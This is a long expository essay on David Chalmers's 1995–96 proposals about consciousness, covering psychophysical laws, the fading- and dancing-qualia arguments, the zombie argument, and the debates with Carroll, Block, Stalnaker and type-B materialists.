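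The reply works well for light, but a type-A materialist can likewise say that there is no reason to believe in experience as something over and above the functions. Chalmers argues that the two cases differ in how people know about them. When people observe external objects, they observe only structure and function, so they have no grounds for believing in a further property of light, but they know about their own experience directly. This is a principled difference if people do have this direct knowledge. Someone who thinks that introspection is just another way for the brain to gather information about its own functions will not accept that they do. Paul Churchland (2011) was still contrasting the successful reductions of light, water and stars with the claim that the qualities of experience can never be reduced.

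Chalmers knew of no experimental result implying that only functions need explaining, and no experiment that compares only behaviour and brain activity could show that something else does. He expected the division to last, and suggested that beyond a certain point the two camps might agree to disagree and work on their own theories. At the Bochum meeting 29 years later, the philosopher Keith Frankish, who regards experience in Chalmers's sense as an illusion, was due to give a talk entitled "The Mystery of Chalmers and Dennett: A Tale of Two Paradigms".

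## The laws Chalmers proposed in 1995 and 1996, and whether a basic law explains anything

Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that functional explanations leave out experience still has to say what would explain experience. The second half of his 1995 paper describes the kind of theory he wanted and proposes three possible components. He defended them at greater length a year later in *The Conscious Mind*.

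### From "not reducible" to "fundamental"

Chalmers took his model from nineteenth-century physics. Physicists had tried and failed to explain electricity and magnetism by known mechanical processes. James Clerk Maxwell and others then treated electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and worked out the laws that govern them. Physicists also treat mass and space-time as basic. They do not explain why there is any mass, but they have a detailed theory of how it behaves, which they use to explain much else.

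Chalmers proposed to treat experience in the same way. If experience does not follow from the physical facts, a complete theory has to add something to them, and he thought the most likely addition was experience itself. A basic property comes with basic laws, and these would specify which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like. The laws of physics would not change. He called this view naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because it adds a property that is not part of physics, and naturalistic because the world still consists of basic things that obey simple laws.

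The precedent shows that scientists can have a good theory of something they cannot reduce, but it is less help in finding the theory. Physicists can test a law of electromagnetism by checking whether a needle moves as the law predicts, but Chalmers's laws are not meant to change how anything moves. The evidence for them comes from what people notice and report about their own experience. Chalmers accepted that such theories would always be more speculative than the rest of science, and he wanted to choose between them partly by their simplicity and their fit with other theories. He expected the laws to be simple because the basic laws of physics are. They would then differ from Broad's long list of laws for smells and colours, and from the laws about billions of neurons that Smart could not believe in.

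### Structural coherence and the case of colour

The principle of structural coherence connects the structure of experience with the structure of awareness, which Chalmers now defines as the direct availability of information for the control of many kinds of behaviour. An experience occurs if and only if corresponding information is available in this way. Relations between experiences also match relations in the information. For example, if two visual experiences are alike, or one is more intense than the other or lies to its left in the visual field, the visual system represents a corresponding relation.

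Colour is his main example. Colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so one can arrange them in a three-dimensional space in which similar colours lie close together. The visual system analyses light along three axes, and later processes use this three-dimensional information. A scientist who knew only about the processing could therefore work out the three-dimensional structure of a person's colour experiences, including which ones are most alike. Similarly, studying a bat's brain might reveal something about the structure of its experience.

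The scientist could not work out which quality belongs in which place. Suppose that one axis of the space runs from green to red, and that x is a colour's position along it. Replacing x with −x exchanges the reds and the greens but leaves every distance between colours unchanged. Someone whose experiences were exchanged in this way would sort and compare colours just as other people do. Human colour space is probably too lopsided for a perfect exchange, but that would only limit the possible arrangements, not explain why a given position has the quality it has. The philosopher William Robinson suggested that the hard problem is hard because scientists explain structured things by their parts and relations, and a hue, as experienced, seems to have no structure.

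Chalmers was confident about structural coherence and expected it to be part of any satisfactory theory. It was the least original of his proposals, since he cites similar principles from 1896 and 1947. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet objected that it was either trivial or false. Chalmers thought that Libet had read too much into the word "awareness", but the objection has some merit. Chalmers argues that the structure of experience must appear in awareness because people can report it, which is hardly surprising for the structure they can report. The more substantial claim is that nobody has experiences that are unavailable for report or control. Verbal reports are a poor way to test that claim, because a subject could not report the counterexamples.

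### Organizational invariance

Structural coherence leaves open what a system has to be made of to have experiences. Chalmers thinks the material does not matter in itself. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a system's functional organization by giving the number of its components, the possible states of each, and how these states depend on one another and on inputs and produce outputs, without mentioning what the components are. The specification has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons. According to the principle of organizational invariance, any two systems that share an organization at this level of detail, and are in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience. If silicon chips could do everything that neurons do, a silicon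 copy of someone looking at a sunset would have the same experience of it.

Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Ned Block imagined the people of China organised so that they passed signals to one another as neurons do, and John Searle imagined the same thing done with water pipes. Both thought it absurd that such a system would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons should have them, and yet it does. To get beyond this exchange of intuitions, he offers two thought experiments about "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. They are meant to show that the actual laws of nature do not permit a silicon copy without experiences, though he allows that one is conceivable.

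The fading-qualia argument starts from an assumption it aims to refute, that a silicon copy of Chalmers, called Robot, has no experiences. Surgeons replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then replace neighbouring neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon and the patient is a duplicate of Robot. The brain's organization stays the same throughout, so the patient behaves just as he would have without the surgery. But if Robot has no experiences, the patient's experiences must either stop suddenly or fade during the replacement.

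If the experience stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron can end a whole field of vivid experience, and swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth would turn the experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because no known basic law contains such a jump. If the experience fades, a patient partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only weak experiences. Joe is at a basketball game and talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels the mildest twinge. Joe is rational and paying attention, and every part of his brain is still doing its job, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely too, and concludes that the experience probably does not fade and that Robot is conscious.

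Searle had described a similar case differently. In his version the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, and hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain supports this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when the patient was enjoying the game. The answer is convincing unless beliefs can change with no change in how the brain functions.

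A more serious difficulty concerns the premise that rational people are not badly wrong about their experience. Some blind patients insist they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers says these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe functions as well as anyone. Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). If Joe's experiences have faded and he cannot tell, his introspection has failed, and Chalmers can call him healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organization alone. The evidence for the premise also comes from ordinary human brains, so someone who thinks silicon cannot support experience has no reason to expect the premise to hold for a brain that is half silicon.

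Mogensen's own objection is that experience might neither fade nor stop at a definite point. Suppose workers gradually replace the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, then as chips replace neurons it becomes unclear whether the patient still has the original, vivid experience, but there is never a dim experience for the patient to be wrong about. This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers doubts are possible. It also requires that the parts of a conscious brain have no experiences of their own. Otherwise the surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, leaving a patient who is definitely conscious and definitely blind but does not notice. Mogensen admits that both assumptions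 are controversial, but they are fairly natural for the people Chalmers needs to persuade, who think experience is essentially biological.

Even if the fading-qualia argument succeeds, it leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, with the patients in between seeing shades of purple, and none of them would be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. The dancing-qualia argument addresses this possibility. It uses a series of patients with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so two neighbouring patients must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. Chalmers then imagines installing the second patient's silicon circuit in the first patient's head,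 next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the patient's experience alternate, say between red and blue. But the organization is the same in both positions, so the patient would never notice a change, even while staring at an apple and paying full attention.

Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than Joe's case. He added that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time, because the molecules in people's neurons are constantly changing while the neurons keep doing the same job. He acknowledged that the argument does not rule out very small differences between the two systems, or differences in experiences the subject is not attending to, and that it does not apply directly to copies that run much faster or slower than a brain.

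In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) denies that the result is absurd. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals in both positions of the switch, it is not surprising that the person doesn't notice the change through introspection. Chalmers cannot rely only on the observation that people usually notice large changes in their experience, because ordinarily such changes also alter what the brain does. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since come to consider the fading-qualia argument the stronger of the two.

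Performing the surgery would not settle whether the principle is true. Chalmers predicts that after a few such operations, with patients swearing that nothing had changed, hardly anyone would doubt it. He may be right about what people would believe, but the patients would say nothing had changed whether or not their experiences had, because the chips reproduce everything that leads to speech. The thought experiments give some reason to accept invariance, mainly by making its denial look awkward, and an experiment seems unlikely to add much. Chalmers nevertheless also expected this principle to be part of any satisfactory theory.

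### Information as a candidate for the basic law

Chalmers did not think either principle could be basic. The philosopher William Seager had found it odd that nature should contain laws about complex functional organizations. Chalmers agreed, and said it would be as odd as a fundamental law about telephones. "Awareness" and "organization" describe large, complicated systems. If invariance is true, it should follow from a law about something simpler, as regularities about falling apples follow from the law of gravitation.

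Chalmers based his candidate for a basic law on information, in roughly the sense Claude Shannon gave the word in 1948. An information space is a set of possible states together with the differences between them. A light switch with two positions has a space of two states, and the state of a colour-processing system might be a point in a three-dimensional space. A physical system embodies such a space when differences between its states affect what happens further along some causal path. The colour example suggests that the same space can occur in both the brain's processing and experience. Chalmers therefore proposed the double-aspect principle, which holds that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

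The principle would explain the other two. Structural coherence would hold because experience and processing are two aspects of one information space, and so share its structure. Invariance would hold because two systems with the same organization embody the same information, whatever they are made of. But the second derivation works only if the information alone determines the quality of the experience. In a perfectly symmetrical colour space, the differences between states do not determine which end is red, so the law would need to specify more about qualities than Chalmers's sketch does.

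He also left open which information has an experiential aspect. Much of the brain's information processing seems to be unconscious, so either the law contains a further condition, of the kind that integrated information theory later tried to state mathematically, or all information comes with some experience. If all information does, even a thermostat would have a very simple experience, and the brain's apparently unconscious information would belong to some experience other than the person's own. Chalmers found this less implausible than most people do. Another commentator, Douglas Bilodeau, objected that information is too abstract to appear in a basic law. Chalmers called this perhaps the biggest concern about the idea, and hoped that physics itself might turn out to be about information, as the physicist John Wheeler had suggested. In 1995 he described the double-aspect principle as more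 of an idea than a theory, and two years later he said that it was "more likely than not to be wrong".

### Does a basic law explain anything?

Any theory of this kind ends in a law with no further explanation. Mills (1996), in *Giving up on the hard problem of consciousness*, argued that such a theory therefore cannot solve the hard problem and provides only an elaborate set of correlations. Explaining an experience by such a law would be like explaining why a sheep is black by saying that it belongs to the class of black things.

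Chalmers answered that Mills had defined the problem so that nobody could solve it. If only a reductive explanation will do, and none exists, then it is an "impossible problem". But not all scientific explanations are reductive. Instead of tabulating how long apples take to fall from various heights, Isaac Newton found a law of gravitation from which all those times follow. Some of his contemporaries complained, correctly, that he had not said why there should be such a force, but people still accept that the apple falls because of gravity. The explanation of the sheep fails because the class of black things is no simpler than what it is meant to explain. Similarly, "this complex brain state goes with this complex experience" and "certain oscillations produce consciousness" would be poor places to stop explaining. Chalmers thinks that a law simple and general enough to be basic would be a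 good place to stop.

This also explains how Chalmers could criticise Baars even though his own theory does not explain why information gives rise to experience. Baars could add a law connecting global availability with experience, but his theory would then be nonreductive, and global availability is too complicated to be the subject of a basic law.

The comparison with Newton supports the claim that basic laws can explain, but it does not show that Chalmers has found one. Newton's law applies to the falling apple and also implies that the Moon, about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth, should accelerate towards the Earth about 1/3,600 as much, which it does. Observations could have contradicted that prediction. The double-aspect principle does not yet imply what any particular brain state feels like, so for now Mills's description of the laws as correlations is nearly right.

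Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes placing something in the causal structure of the world from the sense of understanding that usually comes with it. Chalmers's laws might do the first without providing the second. Soleiman (2015), in *Adjusting our epistemic expectations*, argues that this would be good enough. Brian Earp had objected in 2012 that calling experience a brute fact does not explain it. Soleiman replies that the laws are supposed to provide the explanation, and that the feeling of understanding is subjective and may be the wrong thing to expect from a nonreductive theory. He also suggests adopting an account of laws associated with David Hume, on which a law explains its instances by showing what they have in common. On that account,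 Chalmers's laws are correlations of a sort, as Mills says, and so is the law of gravitation.

Mark Price, a psychologist who also commented on the 1995 paper, thought that the hard problem owed much of its force to unfamiliarity. One can ask why any cause has the effect it does, and reasoning alone cannot show that it must. In most cases people have become used to this. Chalmers accepted the comparison and used it to support his own view. An engineer can explain why pressing a button on the remote control turned on the television by describing the circuits and the signal, but the explanation ends with the laws of electromagnetism, which might have been different. Biochemistry, by contrast, explains life without any further basic law. So if the step from brain to experience is like the step from cause to effect, the explanatory gap is what one would expect if a basic law connected them. The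 argument assumes that brain and experience are two different things, as a cause and its effect are, and someone who identifies them will deny this.

### If physics is complete, what does experience do?

McKilliam's account of causal structure covers both what makes a difference to a thing and what the thing makes a difference to. Chalmers's laws deal with the first. The second is a problem for him because he assumed in 1995 that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has an explanation has a physical one. If a woman with toothache says "my tooth hurts", and the activity of her neurons fully explains the movements of her mouth, then a nonphysical pain seems to make no difference to what she says.

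Causal closure is a fairly recent doctrine. Papineau recounts in *The Problem of Consciousness* that physicists once allowed for special chemical, magnetic, vital and conscious mental forces. Most scientists gave up the mental forces only in the mid-twentieth century, when physiologists came to understand in detail how neurons work. The well-known modern arguments for physicalism date from the same period and all rely on some form of closure.

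One response is epiphenomenalism, which accepts that experience has no physical effects. Chalmers did not like this view, but he thought it had no fatal flaw. People believe that pain makes them pull their hands away because the movement regularly follows the pain. An epiphenomenalist can say that brain activity causes the movement and, by a psychophysical law, the pain as well. Evolution would select the brain activity, and the pain would come with it. The claim that pain plays no part in causing people to talk about pain is stranger, and some philosophers argue that if it were true, nobody could know about their pain. Chalmers replies that people are related to their experiences more closely than by causation, because an experience can be part of the concept a person uses to think about it. That may explain how people know they are in pain, but it does not give the pain any part in causing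 them to say so.

Interactionists deny that physics is closed. Quantum mechanics leaves room for their view, because on some interpretations a measurement makes a system "collapse" into a definite state, and a few physicists have thought that consciousness causes the collapse. Chalmers said that he leaned towards such interpretations about two days a week, but he thought that they do not remove the difficulty. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, for example, proposed mental units called "psychons" that act on the brain. A theorist could describe everything that psychons do without mentioning that they are experiences, just as a physicist describes electrons, so their experiential side still seems to play no causal role. An interactionist can answer that a psychon is an experience, so without the experience there would be nothing to act on the brain.

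Chalmers noticed that the same answer is available even if physics is closed. Bertrand Russell had argued in the 1920s that physicists describe matter only by its effects, which leaves open what has those effects. The view now known as Russellian monism fills this gap with experience, or with simpler properties that together make up experience. The network of causes remains just as physicists describe it, with experience at its nodes. Chalmers considered this the most attractive option if it can be made to work. The main obstacle is the combination problem of how countless tiny experiences could add up to one person's unified experience, when one might expect what he called "a jagged mess". On this view, the psychophysical laws would have to govern how small experiences combine, as well as when experience occurs.

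### Carroll's dilemma

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll says he thinks all of these options fail. He starts from the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electron volts of energy. The chemical reactions in a brain involve less than 10², so brains would fall outside the theory only if physicists were wrong about its limits by a factor of more than a billion. The brain's size doesn't exempt it either, because in this theory a field at any point responds only to what is happening at that point. Anyone who adds experience to the basic constituents of the world must therefore say whether the addition changes the theory's equations.

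Carroll leaves open the possibility of a change to the laws of physics and sketches what one might look like. In quantum mechanics the probability of an outcome a is p(a) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is a number that the theory assigns to that outcome. An interactionist could replace this with p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), where Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation. Alternatively, the masses and charges of particles might vary with their surroundings. Carroll wants anyone who proposes such a change to write down the function and explain what happens to the conservation of energy. Experiments have already ruled out some versions. If electrons could be either happy or sad, the extra states would change the rate at which they scatter off one another, and experimenters would have seen the difference.

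The philosopher Philip Goff, whose book Carroll was discussing, replies in *Putting Consciousness First* that new causes can be added without changing the physics. The Core Theory might be a complete account of what particles and fields contribute, while a conscious brain as a whole contributes something further. A being that knew only the Core Theory would then make false predictions about where the particles in the brain will be. Goff regards this as an open question because neuroscientists know too little about how brains work to rule it out. A single pixel of a typical brain scan, for example, covers about 5.5 million neurons. But Carroll insists in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that if the predictions are false, the theory is wrong about particles it is supposed to cover. Whether one calls the correction a modification or a supplement matters little. An advantage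 of Goff's proposal is that researchers could find evidence for it.

Chalmers's 1995 laws leave the equations of physics unchanged, and Carroll has a different argument against theories of this kind. He compares a purely physical world with one that has exactly the same physics but also contains irreducible experience. People in both worlds say that they have experiences, and for the same physical reasons. Their reports are therefore no evidence about which world they are in, and Carroll concludes that introspection gives nobody a reason to believe in the extra ingredient. Chalmers would reply, as he does to Dennett, that we know our experience directly, and this reply will persuade the same people. Carroll's argument still points to a weakness in these theories. If one of them is true, people's reports of their experiences are accurate only because the psychophysical laws happen to match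 experiences to reports, and the fading-qualia argument takes this match for granted.

Russellians deny that the consciousness they add to the physical picture does nothing. According to Goff, electric charge is itself a form of consciousness, so when physicists describe what charge does, they are describing what consciousness does. Carroll answers by comparing an iron table and a wooden one, each with a coffee cup on it. The iron does hold up its cup, but the wood does just as well, so being made of iron doesn't explain why the cup stays up. The same goes for software that could run on different hardware. In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Goff replied that a laptop's hardware still does something when it runs a word processor, and that this is as much of a causal role for consciousness as anyone could reasonably want.

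Each of them is right about a different question. The iron table holds up the cup, even though a wooden one would too, and in that sense experience could be what moves a person's hand. But the physical explanation of why the hand moved towards the cup rather than away from it is the same whether or not the particles are conscious.

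## Are the bridge principles laws or identities? The debate from 1996

The puzzle about what experience does would disappear if experience were a process in the brain. If a toothache is some activity of neurons, it causes whatever that activity causes, including the words "my tooth hurts". A materialist can say this without agreeing with Dennett that only functions need explaining. Chalmers calls this view type-B materialism. Its supporters accept that the concept of pain differs from every concept in neuroscience, and that nobody could work out how pain feels from a description of the brain alone. But they hold that the concept of pain and some concept in neuroscience refer to the same thing, so there are no two separate things for a psychophysical law to connect.

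### Identity as the best explanation of a correlation

Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, two of the commentators on Chalmers's 1995 paper, argued that the bridge principles are identities. In their view, if researchers found that a certain kind of experience and a certain kind of brain process always occur together, the best explanation would be that the two are identical. No law would then be needed to connect them. In the same way, once astronomers knew that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, they did not need a law of nature to explain why the two share an orbit.

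In 1996 the philosopher David Papineau argued that identities do not have explanations. In his example, one can ask why Samuel Clemens took the pen name Mark Twain, but there seems to be nothing to say about why Clemens and Twain are the same man. Clark suspected that the question of why experience arises from brain processes owes its force to phrases like "arises from", which already assume that experience is something other than the brain process. Chalmers replied that one can ask why certain physical systems are conscious without assuming that.

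Hardcastle compared people who still want an explanation to someone who knows the chemistry of water and asks why water couldn't have been made of something else. Chalmers thought this reversed the question. Even if something else could have been water, H2O would still explain the water there is. The question about the brain is whether the same physical processes could have occurred without any experience.

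Chalmers's main objection is that someone who understood the word "pain" and knew everything about neurons could not work out that pain is a particular brain process. Clark and Hardcastle therefore have to add the identity to their theory as an axiom. By contrast, anyone who understands the word "gene" and knows what DNA does can work out that genes are made of DNA, with no special hypothesis to connect the two. Similarly, someone who knew everything a certain riverboat pilot did, including what name he put on his books, could work out that Clemens is Twain.

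According to Chalmers, the only other principles in science that nobody can derive from anything deeper are the basic laws, which are basic for that reason. In 2002 he wrote that calling such a principle an identity was "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Place and Smart had at least tried to justify their identity claim, Place by requiring that brain processes explain people's reports and Smart by analysing what the reports mean.

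### Working out that water is H2O

The comparison with water needs some care, because chemists had to discover that water is H2O and could not have done so by thinking about the word. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, say exactly what they think someone could work out, and from what. (Jackson is the author of the story about Mary.) They imagine a person who has set aside all beliefs about the world, can reason perfectly, and receives four pieces of information:

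- P, the complete truth about microscopic physics, including its laws
- Q, the complete truth about what every conscious subject experiences
- T, the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require
- I, a "you are here" marker that tells the reasoner who they are and what time it is

The derivation then goes roughly as follows.

1. P gives the position, velocity and mass of every particle. By adding these up, the reasoner can find out which regions contain matter that holds together, which contain matter that flows, and where it collects. This is only a change of scale.
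2. P also gives the composition of this matter. Much of what flows and collects in hollows consists of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom.
3. P and Q together show which bodies of matter cause which experiences, so the reasoner learns that this liquid looks clear and how it tastes.
4. I places some of the liquid in the reasoner's own surroundings, and not only on a distant planet. T rules out a second, nonphysical liquid that does the same things in the same places.
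5. Anyone with the concept of water can now recognise that the clear, drinkable liquid in the local lakes and rivers is water. It consists of H2O, so water is H2O.

No human could hold this much information, so Chalmers and Jackson also imagine a machine with a supercomputer that stores P, a virtual reality device that reproduces the experiences in Q, and controls for inspecting any part of the world. Its user could find out whether water is H2O without an experiment. If the stored description had put another molecule, XYZ, in all the same places, the user would have concluded that water is XYZ. We need evidence to find out which description is true, but the step from the description to the conclusion requires only reasoning and a grasp of the concept of water. Philosophers call such a step an a priori entailment.

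The reasoner does not need a definition of water. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with a well-known example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people judge that Smith's inferred belief is true and justified but is not knowledge. They can do this even though four decades of attempts have not produced a definition of knowledge that philosophers agree on.

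Suppose the reasoner tries to derive that pain is the firing of C-fibres, using P, T and I. P includes which neurons fire when someone touches a hot stove, and how the firing makes the person pull away, cry out and avoid stoves in future. The reasoner must then recognise which of these states hurts. With water, the reasoner knew to look for a liquid with a certain behaviour, appearance and location. But having the concept of pain means knowing how a certain state feels, and a description of neurons does not include how anything feels. Adding Q would help only because Q already includes who is in pain and when. Type-A materialists reply that pain is by definition whatever state has these effects. If so, the derivation succeeds, but type-B materialists have given up that reply.

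The derivation for water also used Q, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. If how water looks and tastes is part of what makes it water, then physics alone may not imply even that water is H2O. Chalmers and Jackson accept this and claim only that wherever physics fails to imply an ordinary truth about the natural world, the missing information is about experience.

### Zombies and Kripke

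So far the argument shows at most that there is a gap in what people can work out. To conclude that experience is not physical, Chalmers uses the idea of a zombie, a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person, molecule for molecule, but has no experience. Zombies behave just as people do. Chalmers does not think that any exist, and he thinks that the laws of nature probably rule them out. In its simplest form, his argument is:

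1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is nonphysical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is nonphysical.

Zombies are "conceivable", as the word is used here, if no amount of reasoning could rule them out, and "metaphysically possible" if they could have existed, perhaps in a world with different laws. Philosophers often explain metaphysical possibility by imagining that God creates the world. Once God had put all the H2O molecules in place, there would already be water. If God could have put every particle in place and still left everyone without experience, then God had to do something more to make people conscious.

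Type-A materialists deny that zombies are conceivable, while type-B materialists accept that they are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Many type-B materialists cite Saul Kripke, who argued in the 1970s that some truths that people can learn only from evidence, such as "water is H2O", could not have been otherwise. On his account, if a planet's lakes contained XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes just like water, they would not contain water, because water is H2O. So "water is not H2O" is conceivable, since reasoning alone cannot rule it out, but it could not have been true. Type-B materialists say the same about "there are zombies". Kripke himself did not think his account could rescue materialism in this way.

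Chalmers replies that someone who conceives that water is not H2O is still conceiving of a possible world, one with another substance, XYZ, in its lakes. Kripke's point affects only how we should describe that world. Because our own lakes contain H2O, we should say that the other world has no water, but if we found out that ours contained XYZ, we should say that water is XYZ. Likewise, someone who conceives that heat is not molecular motion is conceiving of a possible world where something else causes sensations of heat.

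If zombies follow this pattern, some possible world matches what people conceive when they conceive of them. Anything that feels like pain is pain, even though something can look and taste like water without being water. So a world in which nothing seems to feel like anything, even to its inhabitants, is a world without consciousness. This rules out the type-B materialist reply that people describe the world wrongly and its inhabitants are conscious after all. The only other way to resist the argument is Russellian monism, on which this world could differ from ours in the inner nature of its particles. Chalmers therefore concludes that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true. Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* gives a longer version. The name refers to two ways of describing a world, as a way things might turn out to be and as a way they could have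 been.

Type-B materialists can still say that zombies are conceivable but that no possible world corresponds to them under any description. Chalmers uses the term "strong necessity" for a truth that rules out conceivable worlds in this way. He argues that Kripke's examples don't support strong necessities, and that people believe in them mainly to save materialism.

### Do ordinary reductions depend on a priori entailment?

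Chalmers's objection to primitive identities depends on a contrast between pain and water. Block and Stalnaker (1999) reject this contrast in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. They argue that the truths about water and life can't be derived a priori from physics either, although nobody doubts that water and living things are physical. If they are right, the lack of such a derivation for pain is no reason to treat it differently.

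In one of Block and Stalnaker's examples, a woman who knows nothing about the chemistry of water receives a complete physical theory and a description, in terms of particles, of water boiling. She cannot deduce that the description is of boiling water, because for all she knows the liquid around her is something else. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she is missing I, the information about where she is. Block and Stalnaker also imagine "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance that exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. Physics does not rule out ghost heat, but scientists would reject it because it makes the world needlessly complicated. Chalmers and Jackson answer that T rules it out. They accept Block and Stalnaker's point that T is not part of physics, since they had listed it as a separate premise.

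Block and Stalnaker's more serious objection is that armchair judgements may still depend on experience. When people consider what they would call "water" in an imagined situation, they may rely on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from their scientific culture. When scientists discovered that two different minerals were being sold as jade, people decided that there are two kinds of jade. Block and Stalnaker think considerations such as simplicity determine what to say in cases like this, rather than anything people know just by understanding the word.

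In reply, Chalmers and Jackson ask what someone who believes that the world is simple would say about a very complicated world. That person could still say what would count as water there. The belief in simplicity would be false in that world, so it could not justify the answer. Experience may therefore have shaped the concept, or helped someone acquire it, without being a hidden premise in the reasoning. When people really do have to decide whether a word applies, Chalmers and Jackson say that the word had no definite application before and that its meaning has changed slightly.

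These answers deal with the particular examples, but several philosophers still object. Polger argues that Chalmers and Jackson have not answered Block and Stalnaker, and that water remains a counterexample. According to *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, the reasoner needs principles linking the microscopic description to the everyday one, and Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these without making their claim trivial. *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (2011) questions their assumption about what someone must be able to do to have a concept such as water. Philosophers therefore still dispute whether the reasoner can recognise water in step 5 of the derivation.

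Even if these critics are right, pain would still differ from water. Joseph Levine agrees with them that physics does not imply the truths about water a priori. But he points out that nobody can form a clear idea of "zombie-water", something physically identical to water that is not water, whereas many people think they can form a clear idea of a zombie. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) suggests that his arguments could rely on this difference. They would then depend more heavily on what people can imagine, which Patricia Churchland considers a poor guide to what science can explain.

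Even if Chalmers and Jackson are right that reductive explanation always requires a priori entailment, that does not refute materialism. One can conclude that experience has no reductive explanation, or that the physical truths imply the truths about experience after all. Jackson later accepted materialism and came to think that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red.

### Explaining the gap by the way people think

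Some type-B materialists agree that pain differs from water, and try to explain the difference by how people think about pain. Chalmers calls this the phenomenal concept strategy, a name he takes from Stoljar. Phenomenal concepts are the concepts people use to think about what their experiences are like. If these concepts are unusual in the right way, there will seem to be a gap between the brain and experience even if experience is physical.

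Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the ability to recognise something. A walker in the desert might recognise a cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither could work out by reasoning alone that they were thinking of the same thing. The walker recognises the cactus by how it looks, but Loar thought people recognise pain by the pain itself. John Perry compared phenomenal concepts to "now". A person could have a complete history of the universe and still not know what time it is, but this does not mean the history leaves out a fact. Papineau suggested that a thought about an experience contains the experience, much as a sentence can contain a word in quotation marks. That would explain why Mary cannot think about red in this way before she has seen it. On all these views, Mary learns an old fact in a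 new way when she leaves her room.

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can succeed. Let C be the claim that people have whatever special feature a philosopher proposes, and let P again be the complete truth about physics. E describes people's knowledge of their own experience, including which of their beliefs are true and which are justified. The strategy requires P to explain C, and C to explain E. The argument against it is:

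1. It is conceivable that P is true and E is not.
2. If so, it is conceivable that P is true without C, or that C is true without E.
3. If it is conceivable that P is true without C, P does not explain C.
4. If it is conceivable that C is true without E, C does not explain E.
5. Therefore, either P does not explain C or C does not explain E.

To support the first premise, Chalmers imagines a zombie version of Mary. When Zombie Mary leaves her room and sees a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what it is like to see red, because for her it isn't like anything. If Zombie Mary has the special feature that a philosopher proposes, the feature does not explain what the real Mary learns. If she lacks it, physics does not explain the feature, so there is still an explanatory gap, now between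 physics and the feature.

For example, suppose an engineer builds a system that can represent one of its own states, N, by including N in the representation, as Papineau's account suggests. Replacing N with a different state that does the same job should not change what the system knows, so we have no reason to expect it to know anything about what N is like in itself. If the engineer instead starts by assuming that N is an experience, the system might have the kind of knowledge Mary has, but only because the engineer assumed what needed explaining.

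Katalin Balog had given a different account of zombies in 1999, in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*. As Chalmers reports her view, a zombie that says "I am phenomenally conscious" is telling the truth, because its words refer to one of its brain states. Chalmers imagines two zombie philosophers arguing over whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond functions, and he thinks the one who denies it would be right. Balog also described "Yogis", people who can directly recognise brain states that have no feeling attached. Chalmers answers that a Yogi in a new brain state would learn only that this sort of state is this sort of state, which is much less than Mary learns.

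The weak point in Chalmers's argument is how much he includes in E. E includes the truth of people's beliefs about their experience, and zombies have no experience, so unsurprisingly nothing zombies share with us can explain E. A materialist could try to explain something more modest, such as why nobody can infer beliefs about experience from beliefs about the brain. Chalmers accepts that a physical account of concepts might explain this, and that it would be equally true of zombies. But he says that the arguments against materialism start from the knowledge people have of their experience, so the modest explanation does not answer them. Foerster instead asks what reason there is to believe in the gap. On his view, if the arguments for the gap succeed, they support the phenomenal concept strategy.

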